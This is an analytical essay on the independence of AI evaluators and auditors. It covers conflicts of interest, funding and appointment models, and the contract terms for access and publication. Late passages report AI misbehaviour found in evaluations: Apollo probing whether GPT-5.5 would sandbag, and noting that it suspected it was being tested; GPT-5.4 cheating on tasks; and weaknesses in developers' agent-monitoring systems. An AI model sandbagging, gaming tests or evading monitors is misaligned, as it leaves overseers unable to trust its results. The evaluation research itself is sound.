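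*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes New York's definition of a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Under the state's rules, an auditor is not independent if it has worked on the tool, or if, during the audit, it has a job with the employer or vendor or a significant financial interest in either. The rules on jobs and financial interests cover only the period of the audit, so someone who worked for the vendor on a different product could leave that job and start auditing the tool a few days later.

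Developers can sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that build the most capable models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to doing their own testing. The code defines independence only in general terms and sets no limits on shares, revenue or recent employment. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks were acceptable. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and failed to appoint anybody. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms is also more likely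 to find nobody and so qualify for it.

Notified bodies are organisations that a government authorises to check products against EU law before sale. Under the AI Act they examine some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics and in products such as medical devices, while the makers of most other high-risk systems check their own. A notified body must be independent of both the maker and its competitors, which would rule out Musk's idea of having rival companies test each other. But the maker can generally choose its notified body, so the strictest of the three EU rules on who may do the work does not solve the selection problem that Gujarat had to fix.

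### What happened in New York

New York's law, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post a summary on their websites. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 with a posted audit and 13 with the required notice to job applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. Two companies can use identical software, and the law may cover only the one that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor. An employer may also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The city could fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for one continuing violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit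 could cost much more. The published audits are therefore probably a flattering sample.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and nearly all of those employers had kept the same auditor. One renewal is not enough to show that an auditor and employer are too close, but the law would let an employer keep the same auditor indefinitely.

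Most of the faults Gerchick and colleagues found had little to do with conflicts of interest. Some auditors tested the software on invented applicants, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator. Missing data was a bigger problem. The audits compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups, and by a common rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's rate falls to 40 in 150 and the ratio to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure dropped to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing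 data resembled the rest.

One auditor gave tools a "pass" when data was missing for the great majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may have chosen not to publish unfavorable reports. The law doesn't require anyone to publish enough information to tell which.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. One reason was that people in the industry were still unsure who counted as an independent auditor, even though the city's rules define the term.

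In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants often don't know that software has screened them, as the Comptroller notes in a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI Consulting, which would gain customers from stronger enforcement, tells employers to expect it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC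 Promises Improvements*.

### The first platform audits

Platforms have complied with the Digital Services Act's audit duty much more consistently. The first 19 services had to be audited by about the end of August 2024, according to EU Reporter. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* records that in the second round, late in 2025, reports appeared for every designated service except Temu and XNXX.com. The European Commission names each service that the duty covers, so a platform can't decide for itself that the law doesn't apply to it. This probably explains much of the difference from New York.

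Publication is weak evidence that the auditors were competent or free to criticise. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, appeared in the EU's official journal only seven months before the first deadline. Tremau pointed out at the time that the audits were completely new and that no established firm had done anything like them on that scale. Auditors' "proven expertise" therefore had to come from other kinds of work, and most of the audits went to large accounting and consulting firms. Those firms have long experience of checking controls but also sell a great deal to technology companies, so the exact scope of the ban on other services matters most for them.

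### The rules AI evaluators set themselves

For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend rules closer to those for financial auditors. The lead auditor should own no direct shares in the company under audit and should disclose indirect holdings, such as those held through an index fund. Specialists on the team may own shares if they disclose them. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period, though the proposal doesn't specify its length. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on a single client. A public register should list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

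METR and Apollo Research have different policies on taking money from the AI developers they evaluate. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their models, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports on companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo, which also tests frontier models, generally asks for the market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome and accepts no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't take part in evaluating it.

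Apollo's policy makes the payment visible and ties it to a specific piece of work, but Apollo still has clients it could lose. METR avoids that problem but has a subtler one. Developers give it large amounts of free computing for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It also developed an early version of the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable, and many developers now have policies based on that idea. METR can fairly easily check whether a company follows such a policy, but it is less well placed to judge whether such policies are good enough, because it would be judging its own idea.

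### An evaluator with six clients

Limits on the share of revenue an evaluator gets from one client are harder to apply in AI. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries typically treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same amount from each, would get 16.7% of its revenue from each company and exceed both limits with all six.

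If all clients paid equal fees, the evaluator would need seven to get each below 15% of its revenue (14.3%) and eleven to get each below 10% (9.1%). With only the six companies as equal clients, it could instead meet the 15% limit by earning at least 10% of its revenue from other work, or the 10% limit by earning at least 40% that way. Earning 10% from other work is quite achievable for a firm that also tests hospital software or sells research to governments. A new firm with one developer paying it $3 million would have more trouble, because it would need total revenue of $20 million to meet the 15% limit or $30 million to meet the 10% limit.

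Large accounting firms would easily pass a test that limits the share of revenue from one client, which is a reason not to rely on it too much. The $52 million Enron paid Arthur Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. Andersen could have survived losing Enron, but the Houston partners who handled the account had far more to lose. A useful limit would therefore apply to the office or team that does the audit as well as to the firm. For small specialist evaluators, a limit of perhaps 20 or 25% for the first few years, with the actual percentage disclosed in every report, seems better than a 10% limit that everyone breaks or that only accounting firms can meet.

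### The FrontierMath dispute

An evaluator that only writes a test, and never examines a developer, can also have a conflict of interest. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it had asked mathematicians to write. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. On the same day, Epoch updated its paper to say that OpenAI had supported the work.

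The connection drew wide attention in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had seen most of the solutions. A reader who saw the score in December might reasonably have assumed it came from a test OpenAI had never seen.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had forbidden it to reveal the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch would hold some back as a check. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch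 had not yet finished the set of problems with solutions hidden from OpenAI.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the benchmark's problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI's December result. The two scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had tested a different model, probably with more computing time and on a different set of problems. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which counts in Epoch's favour.

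Epoch had two ties to OpenAI, which gave it money and had access to the solutions. Early disclosure would have dealt with much of the problem over money, because contributors could have refused to take part and readers could have been more careful. The access was the more important tie, and a screening form that covered only money would have missed it. Disclosure would not have fixed it either. Epoch needed to test on problems OpenAI had not seen, or at least did not have the solutions to, before anyone published a score.

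### Whether strict rules leave anyone to hire

Strict rules could exclude most of the people who know how to evaluate a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point out that former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. A long cooling-off period has another drawback: the field moves so fast that what an engineer learned at a developer two years ago may apply mostly to models no longer in use.

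The objection is strongest against a rule that treats everyone on the team alike. As in the earlier calculation, suppose an insider finds 90% of serious faults but reports only 60% of those, so 54% reach the reader. An outsider without ties finds 60% and reports 95% of those, so 57% reach the reader. With these invented figures, hiring one rather than the other makes little difference. Now suppose the insider runs the tests, and an independent lead auditor reads the raw results and writes the report. If together they find 85% of the faults and the lead reports 95% of those, about 81% reach the reader.

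Brundage and colleagues propose this kind of division for cases where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people. A recent employee could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit. This works only if the lead auditor sees the evidence herself. If she just signs what the insider gives her, the share of faults that reach the reader falls back to 54%. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could be a "front", and suggest making her sign the findings personally, which has improved financial audits.

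Bans on job talks with, or consulting work for, the company being evaluated exclude hardly anybody, because an expert can put off the talks for a few months and a firm can turn down the work. These bans should stay strict despite the shortage of experts. The shortage does justify exceptions for past employment and shares, provided that the report names each exception and explains why nobody else could do the job.

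### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort and excludes nobody, so developers and evaluators will often prefer it to a ban on evaluators with conflicts. Disclosure works best when another laboratory can repeat the tests, because the evaluator's ties then matter less.

When findings depend on judgment, readers can learn from a disclosure which way a report may be biased, but not by how much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR disclosed that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. In some cases, it had left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly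 relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and few evaluators have been so open. But readers can't tell what the missing claims were, or whether they would have agreed with leaving them out.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that the advisers felt they had given fair warning. The effect may well be smaller in an AI audit, where the evaluator has a professional reputation and the readers are often specialists. It is still a good reason not to let a developer waive a ban simply by disclosing the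 tie.

An evaluator should disclose how much the developer paid it, what share of its revenue that was, the dates, and who was involved, including which parts of the evaluation they worked on. Without these details, "The evaluator has a commercial relationship with the developer" could describe a single $5,000 workshop or half the firm's income. The AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations already requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Evaluators should also give this information to contributors before they agree to take part, which Epoch's contract with OpenAI did not allow.

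## Choosing who pays and who appoints

Even with screening and disclosure, the developer still chooses the evaluator and usually pays it. Someone else could do either. AI evaluators already work under several arrangements, but most of them still depend on developers for something.

### Where evaluators get their money now

METR is funded mainly by donations. According to an August 2026 entry on its *Updates* page, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the previous six months. Its listed supporters include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also receives a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. In an older fundraising appeal, METR was open to gifts from people who work at AI developers, as long as the gifts didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its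 funding, which was a looser rule than it has now.

Apollo Research charges the developers it works for. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the charity that was its fiscal sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can still make a profit and take investors. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, raised $80 million from venture investors in 2025. Investors usually expect growth, and for an evaluator growth may mean selling more to the companies it tests. Contracts between evaluators and developers are rarely public, so outsiders can't tell what most of these tests cost.

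Taxpayers fund the government institutes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, and said its American counterpart, CAISI, was much smaller. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The specialist non-profits and government institutes together probably employed only a few hundred people to evaluate frontier AI.

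Accounting, consulting and certification firms charge the company they examine, and they can work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget, though the money may cover much more than evaluating Anthropic's models.

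Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. When it announced this, it said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's criteria for evaluators, who should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, but Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, may have more at stake. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its programmers use Claude every day, so it would find a quarrel with Anthropic inconvenient.

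### What developers supply besides money

A non-profit evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but if it loses access to a developer's unreleased models, it can't get them anywhere else. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need cooperative relationships with developers to see future models, and that this may discourage them from publishing findings that could end the relationship.

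METR's risk report on four developers shows how this can work without payment. Each company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers might never have learned that it had dropped out. METR also objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety. METR says it offered the exit option and limited its objections to redactions because it needed good working relationships. The lack of comparisons is a loss to readers, because anyone choosing between two companies' models would want them.

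METR has listed free use of models among its conflicting incentives. Free use is easier to replace than early access, because developers sell the use of released models by the token, a small unit of text, and a donor or a fund could pay for METR's tokens. Early access has no market price, and only the developer can grant it.

Developers also compete with evaluators for staff. METR said in its fundraising appeal that arguments about a model's safety increasingly depend on details of how the developer trained it. To assess those arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for developers, and the "skyrocketing" pay there limits how fast it can grow. METR now promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit can't. An evaluator's staff may therefore be tempted by the prospect of a better-paid job at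 the company they are examining, no matter who pays the evaluator.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The last point is the hardest to answer, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. But METR has published bad news about developers. In March 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and in October it reported some in OpenAI's. Those reports probably helped the companies, which could fix the weaknesses. A finding that would delay a major launch would be a harder test of METR's independence.

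### Seven ways to pay

| Who pays | Who usually appoints | Who can cut the money | Whom the evaluator must please | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with safeguards | Developer | Developer, when the contract ends | Developer | Lenient evaluators win the next contract |
| Buyers | One buyer or a group | The same buyers | Buyers | Each buyer waits for another to pay |
| Insurers | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Nobody examines harm that the policy excludes |
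| Voluntary industry pool | The pool's managers | Developers | The pool's managers | Developers capture the pool or leave it |
| Levy run by a regulator | Regulator or a separate administrator | Legislature | Regulator or administrator | Industry lobbies the regulator; politicians interfere |
| Government budget | Government | Government | Ministers and officials | The government has its own aims |
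| Philanthropy | The evaluator picks its projects, but the developer has to let it in | Donors | Donors, and the developer for access | Nobody funds work that donors find dull |

Brundage and colleagues discuss most of these alternatives in an appendix on the risks of letting the auditee pay. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate audit. (Two people from the insurance firm AIUC are among the paper's many authors.) They don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works, and call for research instead. That seems right, since the Gujarat experiment is still one of the few direct tests and it changed several things at once.

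A developer that keeps paying can at least make its money hard to withdraw. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement in a comparison of funding models. Meta put money into an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. A company owned by the trust holds the contracts with board members, and Meta can't end one without the consent of separate trustees. An AI evaluator with a similar trust could publish a damning report without losing that year's fees. But Meta has to top up the trust from time to time, and an evaluator would probably feel more pressure as the money ran low.

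### Buyers and insurers

A hospital that pays for a test can choose one that reflects its own patients and scanners. But other hospitals benefit from the test without paying. Suppose 400 hospitals would each gain $20,000 from knowing whether an X-ray program works, and a thorough test costs $500,000. The test is worth $8 million to the hospitals together, but no hospital has a reason to pay for it alone.

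A large funder can solve this by paying once for everybody. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which is about AI in poorer countries, proposes that donors, development lenders and governments require independent evaluation whenever they fund an AI system. The deployment budget would cover the cost, and the contract would guarantee, before anybody knew the results, that they would be published. Settling this early helps because a funder that has spent two years defending a project may no longer want a candid report on it. Buyers also have less access than developers. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies using somebody else's AI rarely get the developer information they would need for a full evaluation. A buyer can test how a chatbot treats its customers, but usually can't examine how the developer trained it.

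Insurers lose money when an insured system causes harm, so they should want to know how risky it is. This incentive helped make steam boilers safer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how, after a boiler killed a worker at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV, as Germany's technical inspection bodies are called. The businessmen had a strong reason to want honest inspections because an exploding boiler would wreck its owner's factory. Much of the damage from a dangerous AI model, however, would fall on people with no connection to the developer or its insurer.

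An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent losses that its policy doesn't cover. Suppose an AI accident would cost $10 billion, the developer's policy pays out at most $100 million, and an audit would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The audit is worth $100 million to everyone combined (1% of $10 billion) but only $1 million to the insurer, so the insurer wouldn't pay $5 million for it. If the policy excludes that kind of accident, the audit is worth nothing to the insurer. Insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. Koivula and Tlaie doubt that insurance can work without clearer laws on who pays for damage, since the worst AI accidents could affect many countries at once.

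Insurers could still work well for ordinary, repeated harm, such as a hiring program that discriminates or a customer-service agent that grants refunds it shouldn't. Such harm produces enough claims to show whether an evaluator's reports predicted them, and most of the losses are small enough for a policy to cover.

### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025 Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund for frontier models. The largest developers might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the average financial audit fee for large American companies. The contributions would grow with the industry's spending, and philanthropists could add to them.

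The fund would choose the evaluators and pay them. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum standards for evaluators' track records and security. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and the fund could penalise a company that retaliated.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, could start the fund and provide the first money. That is probably the fastest way to begin, but it gives developers influence while the rules are being written. A subtler problem is that the contribution formula can make the fund depend heavily on one company. If one company pays $50 million and five others pay $10 million each, the largest supplies half the fund. Because that company can leave,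 the fund's manager has a strong reason to keep it happy, and the evaluators have to satisfy the manager.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that forces developers to pay into a fund in advance. A body that decides which evaluators are qualified would house the fund, but a separately governed administrator would collect the money and choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern it. Chowdhury's company could receive work from such a fund. The administrator would pay at agreed stages, such as the delivery of an evidence package, and would check that the evaluator had followed its approved plan. It would pay nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The rule against paying for failures is sensible because an evaluator could otherwise raise its fee by listing trivial faults.

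### Levies, governments and donors

Several industries already pay compulsory fees for oversight. Listed American companies pay for the PCAOB, which supervises their financial auditors, and face legal action if they don't. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials. Both are good precedents for collecting money, but only the drug fees are a precedent for no longer letting companies choose their examiner, because the agency's own staff do the reviews. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

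A levy is harder for companies to avoid than a voluntary pool, but it gives politicians some control over the money. A legislature can cut the fee, and a regulator may come to regard the companies that fund it as customers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and the salary caps that apply to government agencies. Salary caps matter more in AI than in most fields because a public evaluator competes with METR for staff.

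A government that pays for evaluation out of general taxation doesn't need the developers' money, but it has its own aims. It may want domestic companies to beat foreign ones, or want to buy the model for its army. It may also care much more about hacking and weapons than about whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice. A government can direct an institute towards the risks it cares about without asking the institute to change a finding, just as a drug company can influence research by choosing which trials to fund.

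Donors can steer evaluators in the same way. METR's donors support research into whether developers could lose control of their models, and people who give for that reason have little interest in testing hiring software. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday uses. Having many donors makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but everyday uses will still be neglected unless some of those donors care about them.

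Taking money from several sources can help when the payers want different answers. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its Research Committee and Review Committee judge projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. This makes it hard for either sponsor to dismiss a result it dislikes as bought by the other. An AI fund with money from developers, insurers and a government might gain some of the same protection, though someone would have to settle disagreements over what to study.

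### Why the appointment can matter more than the money

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to have an outside expert, known as a "skilled person", review it. Either the regulator or the bank appoints the expert, but the bank always pays. As in Gujarat, who pays and who appoints are separate decisions.

METR's work with developers is the reverse. The developers pay METR nothing, but they decide whether to let it in.

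A simple formula shows why this matters:

Cost of an honest bad report = (fall in the chance of getting the next job) × (value of the next job)

Suppose the next job is worth $10 million to an evaluator, and a bad report would cut its chance of getting that job by 30 percentage points. An honest bad report would then cost it an expected $3 million. If a philanthropist pays instead but the developer still chooses the evaluator, the loss is the same, provided the evaluator can't earn the money unless the developer lets it examine the system. If the developer pays but someone picks the evaluator at random, a bad report doesn't affect its chance of getting the next job. A job can also bring early access and prestige, so an evaluator that takes no fee still has something to lose.

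A committee could also appoint the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to bid by submitting a detailed plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids that lack the necessary skills, staff or security, and only then compare prices. If several evaluators qualify, it could rotate the work among them. A committee can match an evaluator to the job much better than a lottery can, but evaluators then have a reason to please its members, who may prefer reports that cause no trouble. It seems better to let the committee draw up a shortlist and pick from it by lot.

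Under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues describe, a developer could challenge an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. If developers could object without giving a reason, a company with three objections and only four qualified evaluators available could choose its own evaluator. Even one objection would let it always avoid the strictest of the four. A shortage of evaluators causes a similar problem. If only two firms can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and one of them has a conflict, only one firm is left and a random draw is impossible.

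Assignment also requires a developer that can't refuse. Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo audits. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks starting in 2028. A California law passed in September 2026 lets the state approve evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. Until a law requires assignment, developers would have to give up the choice of auditor voluntarily. The six companies in the White House accord could do so this month if each published a list of qualified, willing auditors and asked an outsider to pick one at random.

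### The same $60 million, spent two ways

Suppose each of the six companies sets aside $10 million a year for audits, roughly the smallest contribution under Koivula and Tlaie's formula. Under direct payment, each company chooses its own auditor and pays it the $10 million.

Under a compulsory pool, the administrator receives $60 million. Kalkar and colleagues would divide such a fund into five accounts. The amounts here are invented, but the administrator might spend $42 million on the six audits, $9 million on repeat tests and incidents, $4 million on shared methods and new evaluators, $1 million on public reporting and $4 million on administration. Each company would then get a $7 million audit instead of a $10 million one. Repeating a random fifth of every audit would cost about $8.4 million, nearly all of the $9 million for repeat tests and incidents.

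The smaller audits will probably miss more. Suppose an auditor with $10 million finds 80% of serious faults but reports only 60% of those because it wants to keep its client. Readers then hear about 48% of the faults. An assigned auditor with $7 million might find only 70% but report 90% of those, so readers hear about 63%. In this example, the pool does better as long as its auditors report more than about 69% of what they find. If auditors hired directly were already reporting 90%, readers would hear about 72% of the faults, and the pool would not be worth its cost.

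| What the developer might influence | Direct payment | Compulsory pool with assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the audit | Chooses | Can only document a conflict or missing skill |
| The fee | Negotiates | Pays a set amount |
| Whether the auditor returns | Decides | Has no say |
| What the auditor examines | Negotiates | Can comment, but the administrator decides |
| Access to models, records and staff | Controls | Still controls, unless the law requires access |
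| When a model is ready for testing | Decides | Still decides |
| Later jobs for the auditor's staff | Can offer | Can still offer after any cooling-off period |

If the pool were voluntary, a company could also threaten to leave and take its $10 million, a sixth of the budget, with it. The administrator would then feel some of the pressure that an auditor feels when the company it audits pays it directly. A reserve large enough to cover a year's audits would weaken the threat but take time to build.

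A company's biggest remaining influence over its audit is its control of access. It can't pick a lenient auditor from the pool, but it can give a strict one an old version of the model, four days to test it and no chance to speak to the engineers. The fund could buy tokens at the normal price so that auditors don't have to ask the company for them as a favour. It could also publish what each auditor asked for, what it received and how long it waited. Because the same fund would pay for all six audits, readers could see which company cooperated least.

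## Writing the terms of engagement

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still has to agree terms with them before it can see an unreleased model. A developer can use those terms to control an evaluator it has never paid. For example, it can forbid the evaluator to describe what it saw, or keep the right to approve the report. The developer could then keep a serious fault from readers even if the evaluator wanted to publish it. An auditor chosen at random and screened for conflicts of interest would face the same restrictions if it signed the same contract.

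### Terms from both sides

Evaluators and developers have both published their views on what the terms should be. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer. Many of the signatories run organisations that could do this work. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the network behind the letter. The network also publishes AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators fill in. Kalkar and colleagues credit the first version, from December 2025, to Conrad Stosz and colleagues.

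The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, who are AI developers, use outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what an evaluator's report should contain.

Both sides agree that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. They differ most over who controls access and publication. In the Frontier Model Forum report, developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to give useful results, while the letter's signatories want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff. OpenAI's contract lets the company approve publications, while the signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. OpenAI's playbook has very good guidance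 on how to describe a test but doesn't cover who may block the report.

One condition in AEF-1 is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. The checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not about jobs they have recently left or might soon accept. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer to that question was still "No". (METR had disclosed the talks itself, so readers could find out about them.)

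Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. A contract can help a little by promising access to the next few models.

### Scope, access, time and computing

The scope clause sets the question outsiders will examine. In a weak clause, the developer picks both the question and the method. The Frontier Model Forum separates three jobs that are easy to confuse. In "confirmation", outsiders check the developer's own tests. In "robustness" work, they test the same safety claims by methods they choose. In "supplementation", they lend the developer expertise or extra staff, which is useful but closer to working for the developer than to vouching for its model.

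Sometimes outsiders can only confirm a developer's findings. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big developers could have repeated that work, so outside experts reviewed the methods and results instead. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, a step that any review contract could require.

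A strong scope clause quotes the developer's safety claim word for word and leaves the method to the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the evaluator start from such claims and try to verify or falsify them. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors change the scope when something unexpected turns up. A report that never quotes the claim, or that relies on test questions supplied by the developer, suggests a weak clause. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with malicious requests that OpenAI had provided, and found a single method of attack that worked across all of them. Supplied requests can therefore still expose a failure, but a clean result on them is weaker evidence than one on requests the evaluator chose.

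Access clauses vary even more. OpenAI gives evaluators models that are ready for the public by default, and deeper access when it considers this necessary. The letter's signatories want access to the systems, data and tools that the developer's own senior risk assessors use, as well as private conversations with staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people who test models without any agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats.

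Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows how much access can matter. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might block its release, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found clear signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, versus 0% in a comparison condition. OpenAI says this is a reason to be cautious about the good result. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported only the good result. Evaluators with weak access typically write about "the model" without stating which version they used, whether the safeguards were on, or whether they could see the reasoning.

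A developer can limit an evaluator's time without appearing to refuse anything. If a contract gives the evaluator "access until launch", the developer can deliver the model late. A stronger clause sets a minimum number of working days, starts counting when the access works, and adds a day for every day lost. The evaluator needs some of those days to read transcripts. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful attempts, they found that the model had cheated on some, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that had run out of time after the first count would have published a figure more than twice as high. Missing dates are a warning sign, and so is a report that gives scores but doesn't say who read the transcripts.

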